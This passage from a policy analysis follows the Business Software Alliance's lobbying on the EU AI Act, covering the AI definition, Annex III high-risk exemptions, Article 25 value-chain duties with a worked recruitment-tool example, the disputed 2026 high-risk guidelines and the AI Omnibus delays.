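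The Commission adopted the final regulation on 20 July 2026 and kept nearly all the powers that BSA wanted to remove. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request source code, weights and employee-level access. The Commission can also make a developer switch off the logs that record what evaluators do, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which partly meets BSA's request for a limit. Accused developers have at least 21 days to respond in writing, but they do not get the oral hearings BSA wanted. The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

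## High-risk uses, shared responsibility and the details left to settle

The rules on general-purpose models apply directly to only a few of BSA's members. The rules on high-risk uses affect many more, because business software includes tools for hiring, lending and insurance.

### What BSA asked for in 2023

BSA set out its demands on high-risk uses in three documents. The first was a joint statement of 23 February 2023, which BSA signed with thirteen other associations while Parliament was still working out its position. The signatories also represented carmakers, insurers, retailers and makers of garden machinery. They wanted a definition of AI that was in line with the OECD's work and excluded "non-AI tools", and they wanted Annex III to list only truly high-risk uses. They also wanted the Act to divide responsibilities properly along the value chain and to let companies allocate them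 by contract.

BSA's own position paper followed on 20 September. This account of it relies on two short press notices. Agence Europe reported that BSA wanted a "precise and feasible" definition of high-risk uses, and a concept of high risk that offered flexibility and legal certainty. BSA also wanted the definition of AI to be "in line with other global partners", according to *BSA Releases Position Paper on EU AI Act in Advance of Trilogues* (Clasen and Tar, 2023), a Euractiv item that BSA reproduced on its website.

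On 29 September, BSA and fourteen other associations published *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023). They repeated the demand for a short Annex III and asked for a fair balance of responsibilities. They wanted developers of general-purpose systems and foundation models to be able to forbid high-risk uses, or to limit their liability for what third parties did. They also asked lawmakers not to ban legitimate practices by accident, such as sorting people by biometric data. The final ban covers such sorting only when it is used to deduce certain protected characteristics.

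### The definition of AI

The Act's definition of AI determines which software it covers. If the definition were too broad, the Act could cover a payroll program that applies a fixed tax formula.

According to Cunningham, in *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*, the negotiators adopted a revised version of the OECD's definition of AI in the December deal. Officials still had to write it into the legal text, in technical meetings that Belgium organised in January 2024 after taking over the Council's presidency. France, Germany and Italy had declined to endorse the deal before the winter break because they had not seen that text.

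The final wording, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, stays close to the version Cunningham quoted. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce a result, such as a prediction, recommendation, decision or piece of content. The earlier version mentioned autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as qualities that vary between systems. The Act puts both into the definition itself, but only requires that a system "may" adapt after deployment, so one that stops learning once it is sold still counts. The definition depends mostly on the word "infers". The payroll program follows a formula that someone wrote, whereas a program that scores job applicants can derive its scoring method from past hires.

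BSA got what it wanted here, though companies still needed help with borderline cases, and the Commission later issued separate guidelines on the definition.

### Which uses count as high-risk

Under the Commission's proposal, any system intended for a purpose listed in Annex III was high-risk. A program that only put CVs into a common format could have faced the same requirements as one that rejected candidates. Lawmakers could solve this by shortening the list or by exempting harmless systems. The two joint statements called for a shorter list. The negotiators chose an exemption in October 2023 and kept it in the December deal, leaving the exact wording to the drafters.

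The final exemption is in the European Commission's *Article 6*. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions. The system is intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common format
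- improve the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating documents

The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which are always high-risk if they are on the list. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as performance at work. Much personnel and credit software does this, so the exemption is less useful to BSA's members than it first appears.

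The four conditions are more precise than a general test of "significant risk", and the Commission can add or delete conditions. But words like "narrow" and "preparatory" still require judgement, and the provider makes that judgement first. Civil society groups objected to this. In AlgorithmWatch's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, published on 7 September 2023, 118 organisations complained that a company subject to the law could "unilaterally decide" whether it applied. They blamed lobbying by large technology companies and asked lawmakers to restore the original rule, under which the list alone determined whether a use was high-risk.

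Industry did not answer them directly. When CCIA Europe released the joint statement of 29 September, it said the associations wanted strict rules to apply only to high-risk applications. In the statement, the associations warned that extending the list of high-risk uses too far would create red tape and legal uncertainty. That is a good reason to exempt a CV formatter, but it does not explain why the formatter's own developer should decide whether it is exempt. The associations did not ask for self-assessment in either joint statement.

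The final Act partly addresses this problem. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show the documentation to the authorities on request. The profiling rule also prevents providers from claiming the exemption for many of the most sensitive systems. But no authority has to approve a claim in advance, so a wrong claim can stand until somebody checks it.

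The high-risk areas of Annex III in Cunningham's summary of the deal closely match those in the original proposal, but the biometrics entry has grown. IAPP summarised the original entry as biometric identification, while the European Commission now also lists emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

### Who is responsible along the value chain

BSA's demand for duties that fit each company's role was partly about contracts. A supplier wants to be able to forbid customers from using a product for recruitment, and to rely on that ban if a customer breaks it.

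The December deal had left open what a system's original provider would owe once another company took over as provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out the rules. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider comply.

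Article 25 gives companies less contractual freedom than the associations wanted. If a company only rebrands a system, the two sides can agree to divide the duties differently, but the article does not provide for this in the other two cases. It also requires anyone who supplies a component, tool or model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The article does not limit a developer's liability for what third parties do.

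The Act does meet the demand to let developers forbid high-risk uses. If the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, it does not have to help the new provider.

### An office assistant that ranks job applicants

Suppose Company A sells an office assistant that drafts emails and summarises meetings. Company B adapts it to rank job applicants and sells the result to Company C, an employer.

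The first steps of the checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* are to establish whether a product is an AI system and what its provider intends it for. A's assistant is an AI system, but drafting emails is not a high-risk use. B's product is different because the Commission gives software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI. B might argue that its tool only does preparatory work for a recruiter, who makes the choice. That argument fails if the tool profiles applicants by evaluating them from their personal data, as a ranking tool almost certainly would. B has therefore changed the assistant's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system.

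| Company | If A has not ruled out high-risk use | If A has clearly ruled it out |
|---|---|---|
| A, which made the assistant | Is not the provider of the ranking tool. Must give B the necessary technical documentation, tell B about known limitations and failures, and provide targeted access for testing. | Owes B none of this help. |
| B, which adapted it | Has all the provider's duties, including risk management, data governance, documentation, quality management and an assessment that the tool complies. | Has the same duties, but must fulfil them without A's help. |
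| C, which recruits with it | Has the deployer's duties, including human oversight, monitoring the tool and supporting its staff's understanding of AI. | Has the same duties. |

If B used the tool for its own recruitment, it would be both provider and deployer.

A's ban does not change who the provider is, but it could well end B's project. B would have to document and test a product whose inner workings it may not know, and would probably need A's permission or another supplier. The law is not entirely clear, however. The exception is worded to switch off the whole paragraph, including the rule that A is no longer the provider, but the rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation. In *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the law firm Steptoe reads the exception as limited to those duties. The separate requirement for a written agreement with suppliers has no matching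 exception, so it is uncertain what A would have to sign if B went ahead anyway.

A also has to be careful about its advertising, because the Act determines a system's intended purpose from sales material as well as from instructions and technical documentation. If A recommended the assistant for shortlisting candidates in a brochure, A could itself be selling a high-risk system, even if its contract ruled out that use.

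### BSA's verdict on the finished text

In its statement of 2 February 2024, BSA rightly credited the final text with the definition of AI it had wanted and with duties tailored to a company's role. It did not mention the length of Annex III or the exemptions from it, where the results were more mixed, but it noted "outstanding questions and concerns", especially about the timetable for complying with the Act and drafting guidelines. In its statement of 13 March on Parliament's vote, BSA welcomed the new AI Office but did not assess any provision.

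In his blog post for BSA that February, Quattrocchi listed four subjects on which the Commission and the AI Office still had to prepare guidance or secondary legislation: which kinds of AI counted as high-risk, how to set technical standards for transparency, how to comply with the high-risk duties, and how to divide contractual responsibilities along the value chain. BSA had raised the first and last in 2023. The Act included rules on both, but companies could not yet be sure how those rules would apply to their products.

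The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk systems, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, more than three months late, and the consultation on them ran until 23 July. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper from June, the AI Office was still working on guidelines about the value chain and substantial modifications.

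### The dispute over the high-risk guidelines

In July 2025, before the Commission published a draft of the guidelines, BSA (2025) asked it to keep a system's intended purpose as the main test for high-risk status. BSA did not want business software to count as high-risk merely because it could do several things, or cybersecurity tools merely because they processed sensitive data.

BSA also asked for a clearer definition of a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. BSA wanted the guidelines to base the test on whether a company had intentionally changed a system's purpose or core capabilities in a way that materially increased foreseeable risks. If Company C retrained the ranking tool on its own hiring records, it could become the provider under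 the Act's definition simply because the retraining affected compliance. BSA's test would also require intent and a material increase in risk.

BSA's criticism of the draft grew stronger over the summer of 2026. In its consultation response of 15 July, BSA (2026) asked for clearer thresholds and more practical examples. On 23 July, BSA (2026) warned that several provisions "could expand" the high-risk category beyond what the Act allowed. By 7 September, BSA (2026) claimed that the draft would "abandon" the risk-based approach.

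The first of its two main objections in September was that an AI system would become high-risk if another company combined it with high-risk tools. A translation program, for example, might become subject to the full set of duties because a recruitment platform used it alongside a ranking tool. The law firm Gowling WLG also understood the draft to require companies to assess multi-agent AI systems from end to end, with responsibility across the whole system.

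Assessing the whole makes sense because a company could otherwise split a ranking tool into parts that each looked harmless. But that does not justify giving the supplier of every part a provider's duties. Article 25 already requires suppliers to agree to share information and give technical help, and BSA's objection is strongest where the draft would go further.

BSA's second objection was that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk unless every potential high-risk use was prevented. This would reverse BSA's 2023 position, when the associations wanted developers to be allowed to forbid high-risk uses. If BSA is right about the draft, Company A would have to prevent such uses or become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it had never marketed the assistant for recruitment.

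A legal commentary from May, *High-risk AI system guidance published* (2026), makes the draft sound less drastic. It advises providers to keep their contracts and promotional material consistent, since a mismatch could accidentally put a system in the high-risk category. On that reading, A could probably protect itself with clear terms and careful advertising. If the Commission expected A to block such uses technically, compliance would be much more expensive.

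### The AI Omnibus

Technical standards were late too. According to the European Parliament's research service, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The standards matter because the authorities presume that a system complies with the Act's requirements if it follows the relevant official standards.

The EU responded by postponing the high-risk duties through a wider set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. In April 2026, BSA (2026) joined other industry associations in asking lawmakers to agree on it quickly and keep simplification "at the core". Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May. BSA had welcomed the original deal in December 2023, but it was much more critical of this one. In BSA's *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission’s Ambition* (2026), Valembois complained that the agreement "dilutes or reverses" many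 of the Commission's proposals. He recognised only two real simplifications: the extra time for high-risk systems and an exemption for sectors covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation.

The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026. They moved the start date for the duties on Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which gives Company B sixteen more months to prepare its ranking tool. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The machinery exemption helps most business software companies less than it helps the makers of machine tools and garden machinery that signed the February 2023 statement with BSA.

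Valembois's count of two was too low, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also narrows the definition of a safety component, one of the features that can make AI in a regulated product high-risk. Functions that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience no longer qualify, although a component whose failure could endanger people or property still does. The narrower definition gave BSA much of what it was still requesting for the guidelines that July. Providers that claim an exemption from Annex III now have to enter less information in the EU database, but they must still register and document their reasoning, so the amendments keep the safeguards against the loophole that the 118 organisations had criticised.

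Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who also thinks the Act overregulates, supported BSA on the larger point. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had mainly gained time. Most of the duties are indeed unchanged but apply later. How much the delay helps companies will depend on the missing standards. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.
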